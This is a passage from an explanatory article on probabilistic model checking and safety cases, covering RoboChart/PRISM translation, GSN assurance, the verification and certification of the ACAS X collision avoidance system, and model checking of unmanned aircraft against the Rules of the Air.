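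Conserva Filho, Marinho and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing RoboChart with Probabilities*, explain that RoboChart had a symbol for probabilistic choice, but formally it meant only an open choice between the alternatives. This was cautious but made it impossible to calculate a probability. They connected RoboChart to PRISM indirectly, through CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes. Users also had to write properties in CSP, and the method could check only a limited range of them.

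Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, introduced a direct translation. Their example is a robot that delivers mail between eight offices and finds its way by moving at random. From office 1 it stays put, goes to office 2 or goes to office 4, each with probability 1/3. In RoboChart, this is an arrow that splits into three at a "probabilistic junction". A simplified version in PRISM's language would be:

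`[move] office=1 & battery>0 -> 1/3:(office'=1) + 1/3:(office'=2) + 1/3:(office'=4);`

The part before the arrow gives the triggering event and the condition, and the part after it gives the possible next states with their probabilities.

To translate the diagram, RoboTool first rewrites it in a simpler standard form, for example by splitting an arrow that has both a trigger and an action into two arrows. It then turns the states into values of numbered variables, the arrows into commands like the one above, and the events that two machines share into actions that both must take together. Translating the examples in the 2021 paper took a couple of seconds, while the model checking took minutes.

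Automatic translation prevents several kinds of mistake. Nobody has to retype the diagram as code, and when the design changes, RoboTool can generate a new PRISM model from the new diagram. RoboTool also checks the diagram for basic errors, such as probabilities at a junction that do not add up to 1. According to Adam and colleagues, the hardest part to write by hand would have been the clock mechanism that lets the person, robot and detector act at their own pace.

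However, the evidence now depends on the translator as well as the model checker. If the translator has a bug, PRISM will correctly analyse the wrong model. In 2021, Ye and colleagues had not yet proved their translation sound with respect to RoboChart's existing CSP semantics. Ye and Woodcock later defined the meaning of RoboChart diagrams directly as Markov chains and MDPs in *RoboCertProb* (2024). They describe this definition as consistent with the PRISM translation because they derived it from that translation, so comparing the two does not independently test whether the translation is right.

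Even a bug-free translation can change what a property means. Under the 2021 rules, RoboTool adds a transition from every state that has no exit to a new state that loops forever. The mail robot enters such a state, called "Stuck", if its battery runs out away from the charger. In PRISM, the stranded robot does not count as deadlocked, because a deadlock is a state with no outgoing transitions and the robot can keep looping. Adam and colleagues checked their model for deadlocks to increase confidence in it. If their version of RoboTool follows the same rule, that check could not find a state the modeller had accidentally left without an exit.

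PRISM also has no built-in way to represent inputs from outside the model. If a robot responds to requests or to people, the modeller has to describe where those inputs come from, and RoboCertProb adds a way to do this. It also lets users write properties in restricted English, such as "Prob=? of [Finally ...]", and generates the formulas for them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

The last step is to connect the result to a claim about the real robot. Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. At the top is a broad claim, such as that the robot is acceptably safe to operate. The diagram breaks this down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Adam and colleagues do not present a safety case, but their result could fit into one as follows:

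| GSN element | Purpose | Possible entry for the light-treatment robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The risk of eye injury when the robot changes rows is tolerable |
| Strategy | How to break a goal down | Consider each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Evidence for a goal | The PRISM result for a worker approaching from the side |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a goal | The definition of a tolerable risk |
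| Assumption | Something the argument takes to be true | The detector notices 99 per cent of people in the green and yellow zones |
| Justification | Why a step is acceptable | Why the red zone ends at 3 metres |

The diagram makes gaps easier to find. Anyone who filled in this table would notice that the definition of a tolerable risk is missing, and would have to decide who will test the assumption about the detector. But GSN users can still omit assumptions, for example by attaching the PRISM result directly to the goal and leaving the rest blank.

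### Automating the evidence

A safety case can easily fall out of date, because if an engineer changes the software and forgets to repeat a check, the diagram still shows the old result. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) address this in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* by linking each claim to the check that supports it.

In their method, an engineer first rewrites each software requirement using one of nine sentence templates in a requirements tool called Kapture. A program then turns the sentence into a formal property, and RoboTool runs a checker that depends largely on the template. Requirements about probabilities, average quantities or possible paths go to PRISM. Those about the order or timing of events go to FDR, a model checker for CSP. For deadlocks, the engineer can choose between FDR and Isabelle, a program for constructing mathematical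 proofs. Another program records the result as true or false in the safety case, replacing any earlier result for the same claim.

Yan and colleagues tried this on four robots with twelve properties in total. PRISM checked three properties of the mail robot. FDR checked four properties of a robot that unscrews laptop screens and four of a painting robot's high-voltage controller, where a fault could ignite paint in the air. Isabelle proved that the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle cannot deadlock. The underwater vehicle's model contains real numbers, which FDR cannot handle.

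The automated steps other than the checking itself took less than 0.7 seconds in every case. Yan and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to put a requirement into a template, which saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing the formal property by hand and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the safety case. The method therefore takes about as much time as it saves on first use, but when the design changes, the engineer can repeat all the checks without rewriting anything. This is especially useful for safety cases that change while a robot is in operation.

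To test their programs, Yan and colleagues compared the generated properties with ones that experts had written by hand for the same models, and both versions gave the same outcomes. Their work has several limits, most of which they acknowledge. The models are small, and the largest has 25 states in its diagram. The method currently works only with RoboChart. When a check fails, the safety case records "false" without the reason, so the engineer has to look for the cause separately. They also had to add the Isabelle result by hand.

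A template's formal property can also require less than its English wording. One requirement for the painting robot is that the voltage setting goes to 0 when the power supply is switched off. The corresponding formal property prevents the controller from doing other things before it sends the 0, but does not require it ever to send the 0. A controller that froze as soon as the power went off would therefore satisfy the property. Yan and colleagues note this limitation in a closely related template and plan to add a stricter kind of check.

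### Can a precise number make a weak argument look strong?

One objection to this kind of evidence is that a calculated figure looks like a measurement. Readers of a safety case may trust "a hundredfold reduction, SIL 2" more than an engineer's opinion, even if the figure depends on an opinion about how often a camera will miss someone. Automation could make this worse, because a reader of the diagram may see only that the result was "true".

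The mail robot example shows that a "true" result from a model checker can establish little. The system requirement is that the robot delivers the mail, and the safety case supports it with three properties. The robot's battery holds 20 units, and each move away from the charger uses one.

1. For each office, the probability that the battery runs out there is below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices. But eight probabilities below 0.5 can add up to 1, so a robot that is certain to be stranded somewhere could still pass.
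2. The average number of moves before the battery runs out is above 8. With 20 units and one unit per move, the battery cannot run out in fewer than 20 moves, so this requirement could not fail.
3. There is at least one path on which the robot never gets stuck. This can be true even if the probability of following such a path is zero.

If requests for mail never stop, a robot that moves at random will eventually stay away from the charger for too long and be stranded, yet all three properties can still hold. The example is only meant to demonstrate the method, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of a safety case depends on whether its claims and requirements are adequate. They also assume that an engineer will review the safety case before it goes to an authority. That engineer should ask how bad a robot could be and still pass, which is easier to answer if the safety case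 gives the calculated probability as well as the verdict.

Defenders of the method can reply that the alternative is often a word such as "probable" in a risk matrix. That word also depends on assumptions about workers and cameras, but nobody can trace or vary them. In the model of the light-treatment robot, the assumptions are numbers, so a critic who thinks 0.7 is too optimistic for the normal detector can change it to 0.5 and run PRISM again. A verbal rating alone would not have allowed the comparison above between the inputs and the published reduction factors. Being able to check the assumptions is a good reason to calculate the figure, but it helps only readers who look at the model.

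A second reply is that the results are most useful for comparing designs, because an error that affects two designs equally may not change which is safer. This is true for the three detectors, but it is obvious without a model that a better detector is safer. Comparing better detectors with better warnings is more informative, but the result depends heavily on the invented probabilities for how people behave. Reporting results for a range of plausible inputs would show how much the conclusion depends on them. Adam and colleagues do this in part, with three kinds of people and three detectors, but they give no evidence about which combination is closest to a real farm.

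## What did model checking find in the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X?

ACAS X is a system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advises them to climb, descend or stop doing either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large passenger aircraft carry. The developers of ACAS X used a Markov decision process to produce the system's advice, whereas the researchers in the farm robot study built a probabilistic model of an existing design. Several groups checked the advice during development, and aviation authorities have since approved the system for use.

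### What the system does

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, describes collision avoidance systems as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. Such a system detects nearby aircraft by their transponders and calculates whether any is a collision risk. It can issue a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots spot the other aircraft and prepares them for a possible resolution advisory. A resolution advisory recommends a range of vertical speeds, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the systems coordinate their advice so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend. The pilots still have to carry out the manoeuvre, and they may do so late or not at all.

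TCAS chooses its advice by running through a long series of if-then rules, as *Aerospace America* explains. Engineers wrote these rules by hand over many years. The justification for some of them has been lost, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA. Such rules can also fail when a pilot does something the engineers did not expect. TCAS version 7.0 could fail to reverse its advice when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other and one was not following its advisory. EUROCONTROL lists the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, among the cases of this failure, and eight more cases occurred in European airspace over the next five years. The next version of TCAS corrected this weakness. ACAS X instead treats the pilot's response as uncertain from the start.

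### How a Markov decision process produces the advice

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from a report that Lincoln Laboratory had published in 2011. In their model, two aircraft will be at the same horizontal position in 40 seconds, and the system can change its advice once a second. Besides the time left, each state records:

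- the height difference between the aircraft, up to 1,000 feet either way
- the vertical speed of the aircraft with ACAS X, up to 2,500 feet per minute up or down
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder, within the same limits
- the advisory that the system gave one second ago
- whether the pilot is following it

The advisory is either "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot, or one of six instructions to climb or descend, four of which are stronger versions that require harder acceleration. Each second, a pilot who is not yet following an advisory starts to do so with probability 1/6, or 1/5 for the stronger ones. The average delay is therefore five seconds, or four for the stronger ones, but about 16 per cent of pilots would still not have responded to a first advisory after ten seconds, since (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16. The aircraft's vertical speed drifts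 at random until the pilot responds, and the intruder's drifts at random throughout.

Heights and speeds vary continuously, so the original design placed them on a grid, with steps of 100 feet for the height difference and 250 feet per minute for each vertical speed, which gives 21 values for each. There are 13 possible combinations of advisory and pilot response, so the model has 40 × 21 × 21 × 21 × 13 = 4,815,720 states. The model reduces random drift to five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates with probability 1/3, and in the other four cases, each with probability 1/6, one aircraft accelerates up or down by about 5.2 feet per second squared. If the result falls between grid points, the model divides the probability among the neighbouring points according to how close they are. For example, a height difference of 130 feet becomes 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability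 0.3.

The designers then gave a cost to each event they wanted to avoid. The most important is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which in this model means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they reach the same horizontal position. There are smaller costs for starting an alert, strengthening it, or reversing it from a climb to a descent or the other way round. Ending an alert earns a small reward. The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft meet and works backwards, one second at a time, with a form of the Bellman equation:

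T(t, s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) × min over a′ of T(t−1, s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advisory a in state s. T(t, s, a) is the total expected cost of giving that advisory with t seconds left and then choosing the lowest-cost advisory in every later second. The aircraft carries a table of the values of T. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the entries nearest to the current situation and gives the advisory with the lowest cost.

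The penalties determine how cautious the system is. With hypothetical penalties of 1,000 points for an NMAC and 1 point for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of an NMAC by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table also accounts for the option of alerting later. When both aircraft are level at the same height, the system waits a long time before giving advice, because the intruder will probably drift up or down, and the system can then send the pilot the other way.

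### Three properties of the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou worked with the ACAS X team to choose tasks that would complement the team's own checks, which relied mainly on simulation. They expressed three questions as PCTL properties and calculated the answers for every state in the model.

The first property was the probability of an NMAC, P=? [ F NMAC ]. The highest value from any starting state was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,450. The calculation begins with two aircraft already 40 seconds from the same horizontal position, so this is a probability per encounter, not per flight.

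The most likely near mid-air collisions (NMACs) came from pilots reacting late. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore calculated the probability of an NMAC given that the pilot always reacts to advisories at once. The highest value was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower than the 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ found without that condition. This probably exaggerates the benefit of a prompt pilot. In the model, a pilot follows a first advisory immediately with probability 1/6 and a strengthened one with probability 1/5, so only one in thirty encounters with both advisories meets the condition. An encounter with no advisory always meets it. The condition therefore gives extra weight to encounters that resolve without intervention. Setting the response probability to 1 in the model would avoid this problem. Even if that made the result a hundred times higher, it would still be far below 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, so the finding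 that slow pilots cause most of the risk in this model seems sound.

In one of the most likely sequences of events that lead to an NMAC despite prompt reactions, the aircraft with ACAS X starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute, while the intruder descends slowly. If both continued like this, the first aircraft would pass well above the intruder, so ACAS X gives no advice. With 22 seconds left, the intruder starts to climb as well. Seven seconds later, ACAS X advises a descent, and a second after that it strengthens the advice. But the intruder's climb rate begins to fall at the same moment, and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart, just close enough to count as an NMAC.

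Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure required the intruder to change course twice at the wrong times. That judgment depends on the assumption that the intruder moves at random. A real pilot who sees the other aircraft and tries to avoid it may well be more likely to change course at a bad moment. They planned to add a more adversarial intruder in later work.

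The second property came from looking at a plot of the table, which had an area with no advisory just before a likely collision. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P=? [ F ( P=1 [ X clear ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F NMAC ] ) ]

This is the probability of reaching a state where the system will certainly issue "clear of conflict" in the next second although the chance of an NMAC is above 10 per cent. Two aircraft flying level within 100 feet of each other's height are in such a state from about 12 seconds before they meet. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou call this behaviour an artefact of the costs and point out that the "clear of conflict" message could mislead a pilot here. The table probably gives no advisory because an alert at this stage will often come too late but has the same cost as any other alert. A pilot takes five seconds on average to react to a first advisory, and the aircraft then needs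 about five and a half seconds to move 100 feet.

From any starting state, however, the probability of ever reaching such a situation was at most 0.3 per cent, presumably because the system usually acts earlier. The plot alone could have made this gap look much more serious than it is, while the overall NMAC probability alone would not have shown that the gap existed.

The third property concerned split advisories, in which the system starts an alert, switches it off, and starts another. These are undesirable, particularly if the second alert contradicts the first. Again the main cause was pilots who did not follow the advice, so von Essen and Giannakopoulou looked at cases where the pilot always reacts at once. In their example, the aircraft is 830 feet above the intruder and descending fast. When the intruder also starts to descend, ACAS X advises a climb for two seconds. The intruder then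 levels off, and the system switches the alert off. One second later, the intruder descends again and ACAS X advises the pilot to descend.

They suspected that the costs encourage this behaviour. Reversing directly from a climb to a descent incurs a reversal cost, but switching the alert off earns a reward, and starting a new one may incur a lower cost than the reversal. Each state contains only the advisory from one second ago, so after a second of "clear of conflict" the model has no record that the pilot was told to climb. To penalise split advisories properly, the designers would have to add more history to the state, which would make the table larger.

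### How the grid affects the numbers

These probabilities depend on how finely the grid divides heights and speeds. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou evaluated the original table on finer grids, the calculated NMAC probability fell. Height steps of 100 feet are very coarse for an event defined as coming within 100 feet. If two aircraft pass 130 feet apart, there is no NMAC, but on the coarse grid this counts as an NMAC with probability 0.7. As expected, a finer grid for height made much more difference than a finer grid for vertical speed.

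They also simulated the encounters without a grid, using about 38.8 million runs to obtain a narrow range for the original table. The results in this comparison are averages over encounters that start with the aircraft on course to pass very close to each other if neither changes its vertical speed. They generated the "finer table" in the third column with steps of 50 feet and 125 feet per minute.

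| Method of evaluation | NMACs per 10,000 encounters, original table | NMACs per 10,000 encounters, finer table |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking, 50-foot height steps | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Model checking, 10-foot height steps | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 | 2.06 to 2.16 |

For the original table, model checking with 50-foot steps gave nearly twice the simulated probability, and even with 10-foot steps the result was about 15 per cent too high. These errors are on the cautious side, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that their results only suggest this tendency and do not guarantee it. The finer table had fewer NMACs under all three methods. In model checking with 50-foot steps, it was at least as good as the original in every respect, but with 10-foot steps it gave slightly more alerts. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore advise designers to use simulation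 for the final comparison between two tables.

The grid also affects the design itself. When Von Essen and Giannakopoulou generated tables on a finer grid with the original costs, the new tables had significantly more NMACs and fewer alerts, although they had expected the finer grid to improve safety. The optimisation had worked correctly, using the extra precision to lower the total cost by reducing alerts. The designers had set the original costs by intuition about the relative importance of each event, and on a different grid those costs produced a different balance between NMACs and alerts.

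They solved this by starting from the performance that experts want, such as a maximum NMAC probability and a maximum number of alerts, and searching for costs that achieve it. The search works through the Pareto curve and concentrates on the part that meets all the targets. In one run the first eight tables missed the targets and the next eleven all met them. The search could take exponentially long in the worst case, but in practice it needed little more than 100 tables. With a finer grid for height alone, the search found tables that had about 15 per cent fewer NMACs than the original and performed no worse in other respects. A finer grid for vertical speed alone gained only about half a per cent. If table size is limited, they recommend refining height first, with about three times as many steps for height as for each speed.

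### Why the standard tools were not enough

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first tried existing model checkers. These could not express the interpolation between grid points or load a finished table for checking, and they did not run in parallel. PRISM loaded a simplified model, but the researchers gave up after ten minutes, when it was still converting the model to the form needed for the calculation. The number of states was probably not the only difficulty, because PRISM had handled many more in the drone search model. The moves between states in an aircraft encounter are much less regular, so there was probably less repetition for PRISM's decision diagrams to exploit.

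They wrote their own program instead. Every move takes exactly one second, so the values at each time step depend only on those at the step one second closer to the encounter. This lets the program keep one time step in memory instead of 40. It also calculates moves when it needs them instead of storing them. On 12 processor cores it ran about nine times as fast as on one, and the whole search for better costs took about two days instead of more than a month.

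The new program made the study possible but weakened it as assurance evidence, because few people had used it, while many use and test PRISM. The grid-free simulation provides a partial check. If the program had a serious error in its NMAC calculation, the two results would probably not agree so closely on the finest grid. The simulation can't rule out an error in the equations, which would affect both results.

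Von Essen and Giannakopoulou write that their results would "serve as input for the certification of ACAS X". They analysed an earlier version because access to the current one was restricted, so none of their probabilities applies to the system that authorities later approved. At the time of publication, they were working with the ACAS X team to extend the analysis. They also found that plotting the results and following individual encounters step by step was more useful than the model checking itself.

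### The Johns Hopkins study

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied a model closer to the system the FAA was building. Several of them worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped test ACAS X. Their paper, *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, models the aircraft and ACAS X together as a Markov chain, since a finished system leaves no choices open. They developed an efficient way to calculate the probability of any event the user specifies, from every state in the model, and to find the most likely sequence of states leading to it. The events included near mid-air collisions and undesirable sequences of advisories, which can make pilots less willing to trust the system even when nobody is in danger.

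Genin and colleagues report that the analysis revealed several characteristics of ACAS X's behaviour, and that they confirmed numerous observations from the model in more detailed simulations of the full system. These simulations are valuable because the full system does more than look up scores in a table. It also tracks other aircraft with imperfect sensors and adjusts its scores in flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground. The confirmed observations therefore apply to the software as well as the Markov chain. However, it is easier to confirm that a sequence of events can happen than to confirm its probability, and a rare near mid-air collision (NMAC) might not appear even after millions of detailed simulation runs.

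### Did any of these checks change the design?

One formal check did contribute to changes, but it used theorem proving instead of probabilistic model checking. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined a version called run 13 in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), work that the FAA sponsored as part of the development. They proved that an advisory is safe if the intruder is within a certain region and the pilot obeys in time. They then compared these regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in the table. Here an NMAC means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

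The advice was either provably safe or impossible to improve in 97.7 per cent of cases when the pilot took three seconds to react. In the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion cases, a different advisory would have been safe. Many of these counterexamples are false alarms, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X would often correct its advice later. The proof also assumes that both aircraft fly in a straight line horizontally and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The percentages count every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft are in that position, so they do not give the probability of bad advice in flight.

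In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the intruder's height safely, but ACAS X told the pilot not to climb, which led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) about 20 seconds later. The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers were improving this part of the system when the paper appeared, and Jeannin and colleagues report that discussions of the counterexamples had already led to design improvements. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues later generalized the approach to cover accelerating aircraft and sequences of advisories in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*. Their work formed part of an independent evaluation of Run 15, the final version of the system.

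The official validation team also used stress testing, as described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020). A learning algorithm repeatedly runs a simulator and adjusts the random events to find the most likely path to a near mid-air collision. It can also search for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Unlike a model checker, stress testing can't prove that no other failures exist, but it works with the actual software and with three aircraft at once. The team reported its results to the developers to guide the design and assess the risk. Lee and colleagues say the major challenge for exhaustive methods, including probabilistic model checking, is scaling to large and complex state spaces.

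The probabilistic studies gave the developers the same kind of information, and some of the same people took part. Genin, for example, worked on the model checking, the theorem proving and the stress testing. The probabilistic studies could therefore plausibly have had some influence on the design. But von Essen and Giannakopoulou do not report that the developers adopted any of their recommendations, and the documented improvement to the timing estimate came from the theorem-proving work.

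### Should the model behind the table be examined too?

Manufacturers install the finished table rather than the Markov decision process used to produce it, and standard certification examines what they install. An unrealistic assumption in the model about how pilots react or how aircraft move can therefore affect every piece of advice without anyone having to justify that assumption to an authority. The only check on the model is the indirect requirement that ACAS X perform at least as well as TCAS. A direct check could compare the model's predictions with recorded flights, for example to see whether real aircraft change their vertical speed as often and as sharply as it assumes.

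One could reply that only the quality of the advice matters, because passengers depend on the advice and not on the model. A model with the wrong average delay may still produce an excellent table. ACAS X can also be compared with TCAS independently of the model. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used encounters based on over 12 million flight hours of European radar data, so these encounters do not simply repeat any error in how the Markov decision process represents aircraft movement.

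This is a good answer for the average performance of ACAS X in today's traffic, but a weaker one for future traffic. EUROCONTROL did not explicitly model future operations and recommended monitoring ACAS X in service to cover unknown risks. If traffic patterns change, engineers will want to know which of the model's assumptions no longer hold, and they cannot learn this from a past comparison with TCAS. A comparison also gives a score without an explanation. Researchers found the inaccurate timing estimate in run 13 because they had an independent description of safe advice and looked at individual failures. A comparison also needs an older system that people already trust. Airliners have TCAS, but the maker of a new kind of autonomous vehicle may have no such system.

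The table would still need testing even if the model were examined, because von Essen and Giannakopoulou found problems unrelated to the model's realism. The split advisories, for example, probably came from the costs and the short memory, so a perfectly accurate model of aircraft movement would have produced them too.

### What the authorities relied on

In Europe, the main published evidence for approval was simulation. For its validation report to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), EUROCONTROL simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and again with TCAS version 7.1. The safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater with ACAS Xa when pilots followed the advice, and about 47 per cent greater when one of the pilots did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories. The large gain with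 an unresponsive pilot fits the aim of the original design, and unresponsive pilots caused most of the NMACs in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model.

The report also found situations in which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa and TCAS were both very effective, but TCAS was better. ACAS Xa issued resolution advisories in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories. EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended telling pilots about them in training, and concluded that ACAS Xa was acceptable for European operations.

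These simulations used a standard model of how pilots respond, plus a pilot who does not respond at all. The Markov model includes a range of delays between these extremes, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other in this respect. But the simulations ran the actual collision avoidance logic on realistic encounters and compared it with the system already in use, which is closer to the question EASA had to answer.

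The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 in November 2022. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aviation equipment, published their revised performance standards in June 2023. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), a proposal prepared in coordination with the FAA, based the European equipment rules on the EUROCAE standard. It describes that standard's change to the algorithm as tested and validated for European airspace. ACAS Xa received approval for European operations in March 2025.

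In the United States, the FAA sponsored the theorem proving and supplied prototypes for the stress tests, so it clearly wanted evidence beyond average results from simulations. Its involvement does not show how much weight it gave any of this evidence when it settled the final design, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou were stating an intention when they wrote of "input for the certification". Model checking of ACAS X is best described as a tool that helped engineers understand the system during development, and there is no good evidence that the approval depended on it.

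### Neural networks in place of the table

Engineers have also proposed neural networks as controllers for collision avoidance. A network computes an advisory directly from the current situation, so it has no list of entries to check one by one. A small change in the input could also, in principle, change the advisory.

A later method deals with this by combining a neural network verification tool with a modified form of model checking. It divides the possible situations into small regions, and the verification tool works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in each region. If only "climb" is possible, the advice is settled for the whole region. If both "climb" and "descend" are possible, the model checker treats the region like any other abstraction and calculates an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC. If that limit is too pessimistic, the method splits the region.

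The result is a probabilistic guarantee that covers every situation in the model, including those between grid points. It depends on the assumed probabilities for how the aircraft move. The published tests used networks only loosely inspired by ACAS X, and the results are not evidence about the version approved for airliners.

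## How has it been used for unmanned and camera-guided aircraft?

ACAS X advises pilots, but an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, and if it loses its link to the ground, its software has to make the pilot's decisions. The maker of an autonomous aircraft therefore has to show that the aircraft is safe and that its software will follow the rules that pilots follow. Makers of ordinary aircraft don't have to show the latter because they can assume that a qualified crew will be flying.

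### Three Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, started from the UK's Rules of the Air, about 50 pages of regulations for pilots. They wrote three of the rules as formulas:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
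- An aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

The first two rules can conflict, for example when an aircraft about to turn left near an aerodrome meets another head-on. The researchers chose them partly for that reason. They left out rules about specific heights and distances because they did not plan to model such details.

They consulted researchers from BAE Systems' Autonomous Systems Research Group at Warton and then modelled parts of a typical control system. A sensor unit reports approaching aircraft, a navigation manager requests changes of course, and air traffic control grants or refuses permission to taxi. A component called the Executive receives these messages and determines what the aircraft does. The model does not include airspace or flight dynamics, so an approaching aircraft is represented only by a message from the sensor unit.

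The team first checked the rules with SPIN, an ordinary model checker, and then rebuilt the model in PRISM. In PRISM, the head-on rule became:

P≥1 [ G ( object approaching ⇒ direction = right ) ]

The arrow means "implies". With a perfect sensor, all three rules held with probability 1.

The team then gave the aircraft a sensor that recognises an approaching object 95 per cent of the time. If the sensor misses the object, the aircraft stays in normal flight. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the aircraft takes evasive action whenever an object is approaching.

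The 13 per cent failure rate is per run, not per encounter. The operator G covers the whole run, so a single miss makes the run non-compliant. The failure rate per encounter is still the 5 per cent that the team set. The chance of detecting two objects in a row is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and for three it is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, so 0.867 is about what one would expect from runs with two or three alerts each. A model with more traffic would give a lower figure for the same sensor. The modelled sensor also gets only one chance per alert, whereas a real one would keep scanning as the other aircraft came closer.

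Webster and colleagues suggest that such results could help with certification, because aviation requirements limit how often failures may occur. But the model does not relate a run to flight hours, so 0.867 cannot be compared with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The figure also counts missed turns rather than collisions.

Following a rule can also be less safe than breaking it. In a third model, the team wrote the Executive as a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They considered an oncoming aircraft that has visibly begun to turn to its left. Turning right, as the rule requires, would then make a collision more likely, so a sensible pilot turns left as well. The team programmed the agent to do this and had to rewrite the head-on property, because the original version would have counted the safe turn as a violation. A compliance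 probability based on the original version would also count it as a violation.

The researchers call their models "very simple and naive" in the report. They did not fly an aircraft or check the software of an existing one, and they do not mention showing the results to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). They warn that a model of existing software may be inaccurate, in which case checking the model would produce no useful evidence.

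### Twenty-three properties, checked without probabilities

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) developed the agent version further and listed 23 properties for it. Some come from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

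None of these checks used probabilities. The team used Agent JPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself through the possible sequences of events, and assumed that the sensors are always accurate. They refer readers to the 2011 report for inaccurate sensors. The 23 properties therefore describe what the Executive does when its information is correct. The 0.867 figure is a separate result about a simpler model.

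The checks found a bug in the program. The Executive requested the fuel level three times during a flight but deleted the old reading only twice, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route that the aircraft had too little fuel to fly. Simulated flights had not revealed this because the simulated aircraft always had enough fuel. After the team fixed the program, Agent JPF took almost two hours to confirm this one property.

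Simulation in turn exposed an error in a model. To check the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, the team added positions and speeds for one head-on encounter. The two aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model, but 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator. The modelled aircraft had been changing direction instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, the modelled distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. Overstating the separation is an error on the unsafe side, although both distances are well above 500 feet. The rule also held in the model when the team reduced the sensor's range from 20,000 to 16,700 feet in steps of one metre.

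A more detailed model does not always give stronger evidence. If the sensor can report only "aircraft approaching" or "no aircraft", the model checker can try both reports at every point. Once the model includes positions and speeds, the check covers only the encounters the modeller has described, so some decisions may never arise. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

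They call their approach a proof of concept, and the paper gives good reasons for this. The aircraft, VEC123, existed only in a simulator. The team assumed that the requirements were known and that the formulas expressed them accurately. Before the CAA or the FAA could accept Agent JPF's results, the software would also need tool qualification, which means showing the authority that it can be trusted for the task. The paper says that such evidence "could be presented" to an authority, but does not report that anyone did so.

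### A search drone in Glasgow

The synthesised policy described earlier, in which a drone recharged when it was close to base, comes from a series of studies at the University of Glasgow. The first, *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016), modelled a drone with a fixed controller. The drone searches a small arena, picks up objects and carries them to a deposit site. It can drop an object on the way, run low on battery or develop a fault that forces it to land.

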